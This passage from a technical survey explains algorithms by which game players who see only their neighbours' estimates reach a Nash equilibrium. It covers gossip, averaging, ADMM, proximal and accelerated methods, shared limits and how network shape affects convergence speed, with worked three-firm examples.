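c₀λ₂ > (θ + θ₀)²/(4μ) + θ.

Under this condition, the slopes and the pull together satisfy restricted strong monotonicity, meaning that the sum is at least μ̄‖v − w‖² for some μ̄ > 0, for every collection of lists v and every w in which all lists are equal. This is enough for convergence because the proof for gradient play only compares the current state with the equilibrium, where all lists are equal. Repeating the calculation with all N lists gives dV/dt ≤ −2μ̄V. The constant μ̄ from this argument is at most μ/N, because everyone keeps a copy of each action but only the owner's slope acts on it.

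Comparing two states that are both away from consensus would require a stronger assumption about the game. Suppose the players start with different lists, and every list shifts by the same vector. The differences between neighbours' lists stay the same, so the pull adds nothing. The change in each player's slope depends on that player's own starting list, but the strong monotonicity of F only covers slopes computed at a common list. In a linear game such as the three firms', the same shift changes the slopes equally from any starting point, so the differences between starting lists don't matter.

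In *Geometric Convergence of Gradient Play Algorithms for Distributed Nash Equilibrium Seeking*, Tatarenko, Shi and Nedić (2018) prove that a faster, accelerated version of gradient play converges. Their proof requires strong monotonicity between all pairs of states, which narrows the class of games. When strong monotonicity holds only for a restricted set of pairs, their ordinary version still reduces the error at a geometric rate, but the accelerated version is not applicable.

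### Difficult games and sparse networks

For the three firms, μ = 1 and θ₀ = 4. In quadratic games we can use θ₀ for θ, so the right side of the condition is 64/4 + 4 = 20. On the line, λ₂ = 1, so a pull stronger than 20 is sufficient. If every pair of firms is linked, λ₂ = 3 and a pull stronger than about 6.7 is sufficient.

These figures are far higher than necessary. Using the exact value of θ for the three firms, √6, lowers them to about 12.8 and 4.3, but the weakest pull that restores monotonicity is 3/4 on the line and 1/4 when all are linked. The original figures are therefore almost 27 times too high, although the formula correctly predicts that the extra link cuts the required pull to a third. For the two players who chase each other, the formula gives 15.6, but a pull of 6.25 restores monotonicity and about 5.2 restores convergence.

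When a quadratic game has a symmetric matrix, as the three firms' game does, Salehisadaghiani and colleagues simplify the condition to

c₀ > (θ₀/λ₂)(γ + 1),

where γ = θ₀/μ is the condition number. A better connected network can therefore make up for a more difficult game. In their simulation of 20 firms in seven markets, the network has λ₂ = 0.102. When the firms' costs are similar, μ and θ₀ are both close to 1 and the formula asks for 22.5. When half the firms have cost coefficients near 0.01 and the other half near 100, θ₀ rises to 1,005 while μ is only 1.482, and the requirement exceeds 6 million. The researchers found this bound conservative in their experiments, where a weaker pull generally gave faster convergence as long as it was strong enough to converge at all.

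Bianchi and Grammatico likewise find that step sizes derived from restricted monotonicity are too small and make convergence slow. They avoid the monotonicity argument and show directly that each round of play brings the lists closer to the equilibrium. In each round, players first average their lists with their neighbours', which reduces disagreement by at least a fixed factor, and then take a step down their slopes. If the step is small enough, the averaging outweighs the harm done by wrong slopes when the lists disagree. The permitted step still depends on the game and the network, but adding players does not by itself require a smaller one.

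### What researchers assume to guarantee convergence

The convergence proofs in this literature rest on different assumptions about the extended map and the network. (Most also assume that F is strongly monotone, although *On the exact convergence to Nash equilibrium in hypomonotone regimes* (2021) treats games without that property.) Gadjov and Pavel prove results under three of these assumptions, which makes it easy to compare the drawbacks of each.

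The most convenient assumption is that the extended map 𝐅 is itself monotone. If F is also strictly monotone, the players converge on any connected network with c₀ = 1, without any tuning. Gadjov and Pavel prove this using passivity, an idea from the study of physical systems. A system is passive if its stored energy never grows faster than its inputs supply it. They treat half the squared distance between two possible trajectories of the players' lists as the stored energy, and the corrections players make in response to their neighbours as the input. This system is passive when 𝐅 is monotone. The pull between neighbours can only remove energy, and it stops doing so only when all the lists agree. 𝐅 is then the same as F, and because F is strictly monotone, the players can come to rest only at the equilibrium.

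Bianchi's result is a decisive objection to this assumption, because the assumption holds only when players don't need to know one another's actions. Gadjov and Pavel say that a game of 20 firms with a linear price satisfies it. The slopes in that game have the same form as those of the three firms, though, so the change to firm 1's list is a counterexample there too. Their simulated firms did converge, even on a ring, but the symmetry that helps the three firms explains this without monotonicity.

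The assumption is still too restrictive if monotonicity is required only in comparisons with the equilibrium. Bianchi shows that, if the slopes are continuous, each player's equilibrium action would then be optimal whatever the others did. For example, if J₁ = (x₁ − 1)²(x₂² + 1) and J₂ = x₂²(x₁² + 1), player 1 should always choose 1 and player 2 should always choose 0, so they could find the equilibrium without exchanging messages.

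More realistic assumptions are that the extended map is Lipschitz continuous, F is strongly monotone and the network is well enough connected. In terms of passivity, the players' side may now generate energy, but the network removes it faster. With c₀ fixed at 1, Gadjov and Pavel require λ₂ > θ²/μ + θ, where θ bounds the changes in both F and 𝐅. These assumptions cover games in which players affect each other, but the requirement on the network can be impossible to meet. For the three firms, the right side of the inequality is 20, while no network of three players has λ₂ above 3. Adding more firms of the same kind does not help, because with N firms the right side is (N + 1)(N + 2) and λ₂ is at most N.

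Multiplying the pull by a common factor solves that problem, but a safe choice of factor depends on μ, θ and λ₂. These describe the whole game and the whole network, and no single player knows them. Bianchi addresses this with weights that each player adapts on its own during play.

The Lipschitz condition also excludes some harmless games. Suppose two players have slopes x₁³ + 2x₁ + x₂ + 5 and x₁ + 2x₂ + 4. The cubic term grows too fast for any Lipschitz constant, but it depends only on player 1's own action and rises with it, so it never contributes a negative amount. A pull strong enough for the linear terms is therefore strong enough for the whole game. *Nash equilibrium seeking under partial-decision information* (Bianchi and Grammatico, 2022) proves convergence of a different algorithm under a restricted monotonicity property that allows such slopes and even discontinuous ones. That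 property can be hard to check in advance when it involves only comparisons with a still unknown equilibrium.

One can also separate the time scales by making estimates change much faster than actions. The players' lists of estimates then nearly agree before any action has changed much, so the actions follow almost the same path as in gradient play with full observation. Gadjov and Pavel speed up the estimates by a factor 1/ε and leave the action updates unchanged. If the network is connected, F is strongly monotone and the extended map is Lipschitz, there is a factor large enough for convergence. In their game with eight firms, play had failed to converge on the ring network, but it converged with a factor of 200.

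Here too the safe factor depends on constants of the whole game. The bound in their proof is

1/ε > N√N(θ + μ)(θ + 2d)/(λ₂μ),

where d is the largest number of neighbours that any player has. For the three firms on the line, this gives about 208. For the two players who chase each other it gives about 61, although about 21 would do.

Fast estimates also require many messages for each small movement of the actions. When play proceeds in rounds, players can either exchange messages many times before each action update or update their actions in very small steps. Bianchi, Belgioioso and Grammatico (2020), in *Fast generalized Nash equilibrium seeking under partial-decision information*, describe repeated exchanges and overly cautious step sizes as the two flaws of earlier methods. They replace the downhill step with a small optimisation problem that each player solves separately, which permits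 larger steps with one exchange of messages per round. Their proof still relies on restricted monotonicity.

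## How players reach equilibrium by exchanging estimates

Players who exchange messages in rounds need rules for combining their neighbours' estimates with their own and for how far to change their actions afterwards. The earliest methods handle wrong estimates by gradually reducing the size of these changes, called the step size. Later methods keep the step size fixed, which is faster but harder to justify. All of these methods assume that players send honest messages.

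### Random meetings and shrinking steps

Gossip methods need no common clock, because only two players act at a time. In the version by Salehisadaghiani and Pavel, a player wakes at a random moment and picks one of its neighbours at random. The two then do the following:

1. They send each other their estimates.
2. For each rival's action that both of them track, each player replaces its own estimate with the average of the two. Neither player changes the entry for its own action.
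3. Each player computes its slope at the new list and moves its action downhill by the slope times a step size. If this would take the action outside the permitted interval, it stops at the edge.

Everyone else waits. A player's step size is 1 at its first meeting, 1/2 at its second, 1/3 at its third, and so on.

Suppose the three firms start with outputs and estimates of 0, and firms 1 and 2 meet first. Both compute a slope of −12 and jump to 12, the most they can produce. Firm 2 then meets firm 3. Firm 3 learns that firm 2 produces 12, averages this with its own estimate of 0 to get 6, and responds by producing 6. Firm 2 still estimates that its rivals produce nothing, but 12 is too much even then, so it cuts its output to 6. When firms 1 and 2 meet again, they move to 4.5 and 4. The outputs are now (4.5, 4, 6), and firm 1 still has received no information about firm 3's output.

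Plain averaging also wastes information in this example. Firm 2 knows its own output exactly, but firm 3 moves its estimate of that output only halfway towards the figure firm 2 reports.

The step sizes must have an infinite sum, or the players could stop before they reach the equilibrium. Their squares must have a finite sum, so that the errors from wrong estimates die out. The sequence 1, 1/2, 1/3, … meets both conditions. As the steps shrink, actions change less and less between meetings, while averaging keeps reducing disagreement at the same rate. The estimates therefore approach the actual actions, and the slopes that players compute approach the true ones. Salehisadaghiani and Pavel prove that the actions then converge to the equilibrium with probability one. For F, they assume only strict monotonicity, which is weaker than strong monotonicity.

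The drawback is that convergence is slow, because by its thousandth meeting a firm moves by only a thousandth of its slope. An earlier analysis of gossip with a fixed step size showed only that players get within some distance of the equilibrium, which depends on the step size.

Salehisadaghiani and Pavel also cover players who can measure their own cost but don't know its formula. Such a player estimates the slope by measuring its cost at actions slightly above and slightly below its current one, then dividing the difference in cost by the distance between the two actions. The method still converges if the test distance shrinks fast enough that the sum of step size times squared test distance is finite.

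### Games in which only the average matters

Games like the three firms', in which rivals matter only through a total, are called aggregative, and they don't require full lists. In the method of Koshal and colleagues, each player keeps a single number uᵢ, its estimate of the average action, and initially sets it equal to its own action. Each round has three steps:

1. The player takes a weighted average of its own number and its neighbours' numbers.
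2. It multiplies the result by N to estimate the total, computes its slope, and moves its action downhill.
3. It adds the change in its own action to the weighted average from step 1. The sum is its new uᵢ.

The last step keeps the sum of the estimates equal to total output, X. Averaging doesn't change the sum, provided that the weights each player gives add up to 1 and so do the weights each player receives. Step 3 then changes the sum by exactly as much as total output has changed. Once the estimates agree, each therefore equals the true average.

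Suppose the firms' outputs and estimates both start at (6, 0, 0), with a weight of 1/3 on each link, the remaining weight on a firm's own estimate, and a step size of 0.1. Averaging turns the estimates into (4, 2, 0). The firms then change their outputs to 5.4, 0.6 and 1.2, and their estimates become 3.4, 2.6 and 1.2. The true average output is 2.4, so every firm's estimate is wrong, but the outputs and the estimates both add up to 7.2.

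The method cannot correct a mistake in the starting values. If firm 1's starting number had been 1 higher than its own output, the sum would always be 1 too high, and the firms would settle at 2.75 each instead of 3. Full lists avoid this problem because each player keeps supplying the correct value of its own action.

Koshal and colleagues use shrinking steps, as in the gossip method. Their approach needs much less memory and communication. With 100 firms in one market, each would exchange one number instead of a list of 100.

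### Averaging followed by a gradient step

With full lists, every player can act in every round. It takes a weighted average of its own list and its neighbours' lists, then changes the entry for its own action by a step down its slope:

vᵢ(new) = Σⱼ wᵢⱼvⱼ − τ · (player i's slope) · eᵢ.

Here wᵢⱼ is the weight player i gives to player j's list, τ is the step size, and eᵢ again restricts the slope's effect to player i's own action.

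Let each link between the three firms have a weight of 1/3, as before. Firms 1 and 3 then give their own lists a weight of 2/3, and firm 2 gives its own list 1/3. The step size is 0.1 and everything starts at 0. In round one, every firm computes a slope of −12 and moves to 1.2. Firm 1's list is now (1.2, 0, 0) and firm 2's is (0, 1.2, 0).

In round two, firm 1's averaged list is

⅔(1.2, 0, 0) + ⅓(0, 1.2, 0) = (0.8, 0.4, 0).

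Firm 1's slope at this list is 2(0.8) + 0.4 + 0 − 12 = −10, so the firm moves from 0.8 to 1.8. Firm 2 averages three lists and gets (0.4, 0.4, 0.4). Its slope there is −10.4, so it moves from 0.4 to 1.44. Firm 3 makes the same move as firm 1.

| After round | Output of firms 1 and 3 | Output of firm 2 | Firm 1's estimate of x₂ | Firm 1's estimate of x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.20 | 1.20 | 0 | 0 |
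| 2 | 1.80 | 1.44 | 0.40 | 0 |
| 3 | 2.18 | 1.65 | 0.75 | 0.13 |
| 10 | 2.84 | 2.55 | 2.20 | 1.59 |

Information travels one link per round. Firm 2 first learns firm 3's output in round two and can pass it on only in round three, so firm 1's estimate of x₃ is still 0 after round two. After ten rounds, firm 1 is close to its equilibrium output of 3, but its estimate of firm 3's output is only about half the true figure.

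Firm 2 is the best informed but lags behind the others because it has two neighbours with outdated lists, while firms 1 and 3 have one each. The averaging includes each firm's own action, so neighbours with outdated lists pull that action back.

In this calculation, players compute their slopes after averaging, as Bianchi and Grammatico do. In *Geometric Convergence of Distributed Gradient Play in Games with Unconstrained Action Sets* (2019), Tatarenko and Nedić compute the slopes at the old lists instead, which would give outputs of 1.76 and 1.36 in round two. They prove that this version converges at a geometric rate with a fixed step size if F is strongly monotone, the slopes are Lipschitz continuous and players may choose any real number. Only the step size needs tuning, whereas their earlier methods had two parameters to tune.

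A fixed step can work because the procedure stays at the equilibrium once it gets there. When all lists equal x⋆, averaging changes nothing and every player's slope is zero, so nobody moves. In distributed optimisation, the agents' slopes add up to zero at the joint optimum, but each agent's own slope may not be zero, so a fixed step generally keeps pushing the agents apart.

The theorem guarantees convergence only for very small step sizes, with τ below about 0.0009 for the three firms on the line. The calculation above used a step more than a hundred times larger, and both versions still converge to (3, 3, 3) from its starting point.

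### The ADMM method, line by line

Salehisadaghiani and colleagues had already proved convergence with fixed steps in 2017, using a different approach adapted from the alternating direction method of multipliers (ADMM). ADMM dates from the 1970s and became popular in distributed optimisation after 2011. In that setting, it penalises each agent for every difference between its copy of the plan and its neighbours' copies. The penalty weights, called multipliers or dual variables, rise for as long as a difference persists.

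In the game, each player i keeps its list vᵢ and a second list wᵢ of dual variables, which starts at zero. Let nᵢ be the number of its neighbours. The method has three positive constants: c sets how fast the dual variables grow, c₀ is the extra pull between neighbours from the previous section, and βᵢ limits how far player i moves in one round. They are combined in the divisor Dᵢ = βᵢ + 2(c + c₀)nᵢ. Each round has four lines:

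1. Neighbours exchange their lists vᵢ.
2. Each player adds the current disagreement to its dual variables: wᵢ ← wᵢ + c Σⱼ (vᵢ − vⱼ).
3. It updates its action: xᵢ ← xᵢ − (1/Dᵢ)[slopeᵢ(vᵢ) + wᵢᵢ + (c + c₀) Σⱼ (xᵢ − vⱼᵢ)]. If the result is outside Ωᵢ, the player takes the nearest permitted action.
4. It updates its estimate of every other player k: vᵢₖ ← vᵢₖ − (1/Dᵢ)[wᵢₖ + (c + c₀) Σⱼ (vᵢₖ − vⱼₖ)].

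The sums run over player i's neighbours, and lines 3 and 4 both use the lists from line 1. These two lines differ only in the slope and the limit on permitted actions, because a player minimises its cost over its own action alone.

For the three firms, let c = c₀ = 1, β₁ = β₃ = 6 and β₂ = 2, which makes every divisor 10. Starting from 0, all three firms again produce 1.2 after round one. In round two, firm 1's dual variables become (1.2, −1.2, 0). The first entry is positive because firm 2's list puts firm 1's output too low, and the second is negative because firm 1's own list puts firm 2's output too low. Firm 1's slope is −9.6, the dual variable adds 1.2, and the pull towards firm 2's list adds 2(1.2) = 2.4. The bracket in line 3 is therefore −6, and firm 1 moves to 1.8. Firm 2 moves to 1.44. These outputs happen to match those in the averaging example, but firm 1's estimate of x₂ is 0.36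 instead of 0.4.

The dual variables must not distort the final outcome. Suppose the values have stopped changing. Line 2 then requires neighbours to agree, so all lists are equal. With no disagreement left, line 4 requires every dual variable for another player's action to be zero. This leaves wᵢᵢ, which affects player i's own action. Each link adds opposite amounts to the dual variables of the two players it joins, so the dual variables for any one action always sum to zero across the players. The other players' dual variables for player i's action are all zero, so wᵢᵢ must be zero too. Line 3 then reduces to the ordinary condition for a best response, and the common list is the Nash equilibrium.

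Since w₁₁ returns to zero, the differences between firm 1's output and firm 2's estimate of it must cancel out over the whole run. Firm 2 underestimates firm 1's output at the start, so it has to overestimate it later. Distributed optimisation does not have this side effect.

In standard ADMM, each player would minimise its whole cost function plus the penalties for disagreement in every round. This method is called "inexact" because the player instead replaces its cost function with a linear approximation at its current list and adds a penalty, governed by βᵢ, for moving far from that list. The formula in line 3 then gives the new action directly.

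Salehisadaghiani and colleagues prove convergence for any positive c if c₀ is above the threshold for restricted strong monotonicity and the βᵢ are large enough. They say the features taken from ADMM were instrumental in proving convergence with fixed steps. Tatarenko and Nedić's later proof shows that players can do without the dual variables, at least when actions are unconstrained. If the dual variables stayed at zero, lines 3 and 4 would be another form of averaging followed by a gradient step.

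### Testing the ADMM method

Salehisadaghiani and colleagues tested their method in three simulations. The first two use the 20 firms and seven markets from the previous section, and each firm supplies the same quantity to every market it serves. The network is poorly connected because most links join firms on the same continent, and only one or two firms per continent are linked to a firm on another continent. In the first simulation, where the firms have similar costs, they set c₀ to the required 22.5, with c = 1 and βᵢ = 10. The firms converged quickly.

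The simulation was an easy test because the firms hardly affect one another. An extra unit of supply lowers a market's price by only 0.01, so even a firm with poor estimates would choose nearly the right output. The simulation shows that the method works on a sparse network when the theoretical conditions hold, but it gives little evidence of how the method would perform in markets where firms strongly affect one another.

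In the second simulation, the harder case, ten firms have far lower costs than the other ten, and an extra unit of supply now lowers the price by between 1 and 10. Constants much smaller than the 6 million the theory requires worked. In one run of 10,000 rounds, half the firms in each group started at their maximum output and the other half at zero. The low-cost firms ended with high outputs and the high-cost firms with low ones, wherever they had started.

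The third simulation has 15 users who send data through a wireless network with 16 links. Each user chooses a data rate between 0 and 10 along a fixed path. A user's cost rises with the delay on the links it uses and falls with the amount of data it sends. The communication network has λ₂ = 0.18, and the theory requires a c₀ of 30.7. With c₀ = 31, c = 1 and βᵢ = 14, the ADMM method was about two orders of magnitude faster than Salehisadaghiani and Pavel's gossip method with shrinking step sizes.

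If this comparison counts rounds, it overstates the saving in messages. Only one pair of players communicates in each gossip round, but every pair of neighbours does in each ADMM round, and a connected network of 15 users has at least 14 such pairs. A hundredfold saving in rounds would then be at most about a sevenfold saving in exchanges between pairs. The theorem also doesn't fully cover this game, because the delay cost grows without limit as a link fills up, so the theorem's conditions hold only locally.

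A single run that converges below the threshold, as in the second simulation, is enough to show that a condition is stricter than necessary. A single failure would also disprove a general claim of convergence. However, successful runs cannot show that a method will work in other games or on other networks, and these three simulations cover only two networks and a few sets of costs. They also don't show how small c₀ can safely be in a new game, so a designer would have to find out by trial and error or use the value that guarantees convergence but makes it slow.

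### Proximal best response

A gradient step uses only the slope at the current point, so a long step can overshoot. A player could instead minimise its whole cost, but if its estimates of the others' actions are wrong, this can also take it far from the equilibrium. In *A fully-distributed proximal-point algorithm for Nash equilibrium seeking with linear convergence rate*, Bianchi, Belgioioso and Grammatico (2019) compromise by having each player minimise its whole cost plus a penalty for moving away from its current action and from its neighbours' estimates of that action.

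Each round has two steps after the exchange of lists:

1. For each rival's action, the player forms the weighted average of its own estimate and its neighbours'. It then moves its estimate halfway towards that average.
2. It chooses the permitted action y that minimises

Jᵢ(y, v₋ᵢ) + (1/2τ)(y − xᵢ)² + (1/2τ)(y − mᵢ)².

Here v₋ᵢ stands for the player's new estimates of the others' actions, xᵢ is its current action, and mᵢ is the weighted average of the values that it and its neighbours hold for that action. A larger τ weakens the penalties and allows bigger moves.

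In the example, when τ = 1, each firm produces the amount halfway between its best response to the new estimates and the average of xᵢ and mᵢ. If everything starts at 0, each firm's best response is 6, so all three produce 3 after round one. This is the equilibrium, but the firms don't stay there because their estimates of one another are still 0. In round two, firm 1 estimates that firm 2 produces 0.5 and firm 3 produces nothing. Its best response is 5.75 and the average of x₁ and m₁ is 2.5, so it moves to 4.125. Firm 2 moves to 3.75. The outputs later return to 3 as the estimates improve.

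Bianchi and colleagues weight the two penalties so that players need to exchange messages only once per round. With a standard proximal step, each player would need to know its neighbours' lists after the step as well as before it, so players would have to exchange messages many times within each round. The weighting makes the unknown new lists cancel out of the equations.

They prove geometric convergence under the usual conditions of strong monotonicity and Lipschitz continuity, but again only for small values of τ. For the three firms on the line, the proof requires τ to be below about 0.026, although the firms also converge with τ = 1 when they start from zero.

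Bianchi and colleagues compared the proximal method with others in a simulation of ten mobile sensors. Each sensor chooses a position on a plane, weighing its own task against staying near the others, but it can't measure where they are. The researchers first gave each method the best step size with a theoretical guarantee. The proximal method was far faster than two gradient methods, including the one by Tatarenko and Nedić. But a method with a cautious proof has to take tiny steps, so this test partly compared the proofs. The researchers therefore repeated it with all step sizes 100 times larger. Every method became faster, and the proximal method was still ahead by orders of magnitude. In another test, they confined the sensors' positions to a small square and added the ADMM method to the comparison.

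This method takes fewer rounds but more computation, because each player solves an optimisation problem in every round. For quadratic costs, such as those of the three firms, the solution is a simple formula. In other games the player may need an iterative solver, which can still be worthwhile for wireless devices that use more energy to send messages than to compute. In their 2020 paper, Bianchi and colleagues prove that players need not solve these problems exactly, as long as the errors shrink fast enough to have a finite sum. They also adapt the method to aggregative games, where each player keeps one estimate of the aggregate instead of a full list, and report that acceleration can halve the number of rounds in simulations.

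### When players share a limit

So far, no player's choice has restricted what another may do. Suppose now that the three firms ship their goods through the same warehouse, which can hold 6 units. Firm 1 may then produce at most 6 − x₂ − x₃. In a generalised Nash equilibrium, the players' actions satisfy such shared limits, and no player can lower its cost by changing only its own action within them.

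Shared limits can create many equilibria. When total output is 6, firm i would gain 6 − xᵢ per unit from a small increase in output, so no firm would gain by producing less. The warehouse prevents any firm from producing more. Every division of the 6 units is therefore a generalised equilibrium, including (1, 2, 3) and (6, 0, 0).

Researchers usually look for the variational equilibrium, in which a little more room under the shared limit would be worth the same to every player. At (1, 2, 3), an extra unit of space is worth 5 to firm 1 but 3 to firm 3. At (2, 2, 2), it is worth 4 to every firm, so this is the variational equilibrium. A variational equilibrium solves the variational inequality over all combinations of actions that respect the limit, and it is unique if F is strongly monotone.

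In their 2020 paper, Bianchi and colleagues extend the proximal method to find the variational equilibrium. Each player knows only its own part of the constraint. Firm 1, for example, knows that it uses x₁ units of space and has a nominal share of 2. Each player estimates the common price and adds a charge at that estimated price to its cost. The estimate rises when the player uses more than its share and falls when it uses less. Another variable accumulates the differences between neighbours' price estimates and corrects for them, so that a firm may exceed its share if another leaves some unused. The players converge to this equilibrium.

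However, the players may break the limit before they reach equilibrium. In the averaging example, total output passes 6 in round three. A price that rises only after players break the limit comes too late if the limit protects a power line or keeps aircraft apart.

*Safe Distributed Generalized Nash Equilibrium Seeking via Control Barrier Functions* (2026) gives a method that keeps players within the limit at all times, even while their estimates are wrong. It restricts how quickly they may approach the limit. For the warehouse, the rule would be

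dX/dt ≤ κ(6 − X),

where κ is a positive constant. If κ = 2 and the firms produce 3 units in total, output may grow at a rate of up to 6. At a total of 5.9 it may grow at a rate of only 0.2, and at 6 it may not grow at all. Firms that start within the limit therefore never cross it.

Each player chooses its price by solving a small optimisation problem that keeps the price as low as the rule allows. Wrong estimates can't push the players over the limit, because the limit depends on true actions and each player knows its own. Estimates affect only the slopes, so errors in them can send the players in a poor direction. The players stay within the limit for any positive κ, but the convergence proof requires κ to be above a threshold that depends on the game and the network.

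In a test with four companies in three markets with limited capacity, a conventional method exceeded at least one limit early on and then gradually returned within the limits. The new method stayed within all of them, whether the companies had full or partial information. An interior-point method keeps players away from the limit by adding a penalty that grows as they approach it. When this method and the new one both started exactly at the equilibrium, the penalty pushed the companies away for a time, but the new method left them where they were.

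The guarantee requires that players start within the limits, that the constraints are linear in the actions, and that time is continuous. A player that moves in rounds could exceed the limit in a single step, and the researchers leave that case open. Each player's price also depends on its neighbours' prices at the same instant, so a real network would probably need several messages to settle the prices before each move.

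### Players with unknown dynamics

All the methods above assume that a player can set its action directly. A drone can only control its motors, and its position then depends on its speed, its weight and the wind. *Robust Data-Driven Nash Equilibrium Seeking under Partial-Decision Information* (2026) studies such players when nobody knows the equations that link their controls to their positions. Each player knows its own quadratic cost and may have equality constraints on its own position, but the players share no constraints.

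Each player's controller computes a slope from the player's estimates, adjusts it for the player's constraints and steers it towards zero. The players are at the equilibrium when their estimates agree, all the constraints hold and every adjusted slope is zero. A controller would normally measure the distance to its target and reduce it, but these controllers use the slope because no player knows the equilibrium in advance.

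Neighbours exchange estimates to make the slopes accurate, and another part of the controller cancels disturbances such as a periodic gust of wind. To design the controller, the player tries out some control inputs, records how the system responds, and solves an optimisation problem whose constraints guarantee stability for every system consistent with the noisy data. If that problem has a solution, the players converge to the equilibrium.

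The method still requires that the players know the pattern that generates the disturbances, though not their size, and that the game have a single equilibrium. An extension covers some nonlinear systems, but only with constant disturbances. The researchers tested the method in simulations of networks of unmanned aircraft and a formation of rotary-wing aircraft.

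## How fast they get there, and what the network costs

A method converges geometrically if the distance to the equilibrium after k rounds is at most C·ρᵏ, for some constant C and some ρ below 1. Each extra digit of accuracy then takes about the same number of extra rounds. Researchers often write such a guarantee as exp(−k/K), so cutting the error to a thousandth takes about 6.9·K rounds. In games with a strongly monotone pseudo-gradient, K depends on the condition number γ, the number of players and the network.

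### What the condition number costs

Suppose that everyone sees every action and takes steps of fixed size α down its slope. If the equilibrium is inside the action sets, the squared distance to it after one round is at most

(1 − 2αμ + α²ℓ²)‖x − x⋆‖².

The μ term represents the pull towards the equilibrium, and the ℓ term accounts for overshooting. The best step size, α = μ/ℓ², makes the bracket equal to 1 − 1/γ², so the squared distance falls roughly as exp(−k/γ²).

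The game in which two players chase each other shows that plain gradient steps can be this slow. It has μ = 1 and ℓ² = 26, and the bracket is exact. Even with the best step, the distance shrinks by only 2% per round, so cutting it to a thousandth takes about 350 rounds. The three firms converge much faster than their guarantee because their matrix is symmetric. With a step of 0.4, their distance shrinks by 40% per round.

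More sophisticated methods converge at a rate of exp(−k/γ) when each player sees all the others' actions. *Fast Distributed Nash Equilibrium Seeking in Monotone Games* (Tatarenko and Nedić, 2025) traces this rate to a 2011 method by Nesterov and Scrimali, in which players compute their slopes twice per round. Operator extrapolation, a later method, needs only one computation per round.

Early guarantees for players who hear only from neighbours were much weaker. Tatarenko and Nedić give a convergence rate of exp(−k/γ⁴) for their earlier gradient method. The accelerated method by Tatarenko and colleagues improved this to exp(−k/γ³), but only for games in which the number of players, the Lipschitz constant and the strong monotonicity constant satisfy a restrictive condition. The 2025 method achieves exp(−k/γ²) without that condition.

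| What players see | Method | Error falls like | Rounds to a thousandth, γ = 4 | Rounds to a thousandth, γ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All actions | Gradient play | exp(−k/γ²) | 111 | 691 |
| All actions | Operator extrapolation | exp(−k/γ) | 28 | 69 |
| Neighbours' messages | Gradient play with averaging (2019) | exp(−k/γ⁴) | 1,768 | 69,078 |
| Neighbours' messages | Accelerated gradient play, narrower class | exp(−k/γ³) | 442 | 6,908 |
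| Neighbours' messages | Accelerated Direct Method (2025) | exp(−k/γ²) | 111 | 691 |

The round counts are 6.9 times the power of γ. They leave out constant factors, the number of players and the network, so they show how the guarantees grow with γ but don't predict how long a run will take.

### The Accelerated Direct Method

In this method each player i keeps a full list vᵢ, as before. Every round has four steps:

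1. The player takes the weighted average of its own list and its neighbours' lists. Call the result v̂ᵢ.
2. It computes its slope at v̂ᵢ.
3. It computes a correction: its slope at vᵢ, the list it held before averaging, minus its slope at the previous round's averaged list.
4. It adds λ times the correction to the slope from step 2, multiplies the sum by the step size α, and subtracts the result from its own entry in v̂ᵢ. If this takes the action outside the permitted interval, it stops at the edge. It keeps the other entries of v̂ᵢ as its new estimates.

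The factor λ is slightly below 1. Players exchange messages once per round and compute two new slopes, since they can store the third.

The correction adds the most recent change in slope to the current slope to forecast the next one, because the slope will have changed by the time a player has moved. This helps most in games where players chase each other. If the two players in the earlier example see each other's actions and use this forecast with α = 0.1 and λ = 1, their distance from the equilibrium eventually shrinks by about 27% per round, compared with 2% for the best plain step.

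On a network the forecast contains less information. The two lists in step 3 differ only in the player's own action, because the player carried over all the other entries unchanged. The correction therefore covers only the effect of the player's own last move, and the player learns about rivals through averaging.

The three firms on the line use the same weights and step size as in the earlier averaging example, with λ = 1. After all three have moved from 0 to 1.2, firm 1's slope at its averaged list is −10, as before. Its own last move raised its slope from −12 to −9.6, so the correction is 2.4. Adding this gives a slope of −7.6, and firm 1 moves to 1.56 instead of 1.8, so in this game the correction slows it down.

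Tatarenko and Nedić prove that after k steps, the squared distance of all lists from the equilibrium falls like exp(−k/(γ²N²)), with suitable constants, where N is the number of players. This result requires strong monotonicity only between the equilibrium and other points. The method also converges in games that are merely monotone, but more slowly. They give exp(−k/(γ⁴N³)) for the earlier direct method and exp(−k/(γ⁶N⁶)) for the oldest one. With 20 players and γ = 4, the denominators are 6,400 for the new method, about 2 million for the earlier direct method and about 262 billion for the oldest.

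This comparison is less favourable to the new method than it looks. Tatarenko and Nedić also assign exp(−k/γ⁴) to the method of Bianchi and Grammatico, in which players average first and then take a plain gradient step, but the theorem behind that method already supported a better rate, with γ² in place of γ⁴. For small α, the squared distance shrinks each round by a fraction of about 2αμ/N, minus a term proportional to α²ℓ²/N. The best α is therefore proportional to μ/ℓ², which makes that fraction proportional to 1/(γ²N).

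For the three firms on the line, the plain method has a much stronger guarantee than the Accelerated Direct Method. With the best step its theorem allows, the plain method cuts the error to a thousandth within about 2,250 rounds. The constants in the accelerated method's theorem give a bound of about 58,000 rounds.

In simulations with 20 and 40 players on randomly generated trees, the new method converged faster than the two older methods Tatarenko and Nedić compared it with. The comparison did not include the version that averages first, so the simulations do not show how much the correction itself contributes.

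### How the shape of the network affects speed

The weights that players use for averaging form the mixing matrix W, whose entry wᵢⱼ is the weight player i gives to player j's list. If W is symmetric and its rows add up to 1, averaging preserves the mean of the players' numbers. One round then shrinks their disagreement to at most σ times its previous size:

‖Wz − z̄‖ ≤ σ‖z − z̄‖.

Here z lists the players' numbers, z̄ is the vector with their mean in every entry, and σ is the second-largest singular value of W. The largest is 1 and corresponds to full agreement. For the three firms on the line, σ is 2/3. If all three are linked and each gives equal weight to all three numbers, including its own, σ is 0 and they agree after one round.

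The network's shape matters much more as the number of players grows. The next table uses a weight of 1/3 on each link of the line and the ring, and equal weights on the complete graph, where every pair of players is linked.

| Network | Links with 100 players | σ with 10 players | Rounds to cut disagreement to a thousandth, 10 players | The same, 100 players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line | 99 | 0.967 | 209 | about 21,000 |
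| Ring | 100 | 0.873 | 51 | about 5,200 |
| Complete graph | 4,950 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Joining the two ends of a line makes averaging about four times as fast, but on both networks ten times as many players need about a hundred times as many rounds. *Network Topology and Communication-Computation Tradeoffs in Decentralized Optimization* (Nedić, Olshevsky and Rabbat, 2017) shows that if players choose suitable weights, the number of rounds grows no faster than N² on any connected network, where N is the number of players. On a two-dimensional grid that wraps around at its edges, it grows only like N.

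Expander graphs are sparse networks that allow fast averaging. They spread information nearly as well as the complete graph, and the number of rounds does not grow with N. Nedić and colleagues recommend them to designers who can choose the network, because they need few rounds and each round uses few links.

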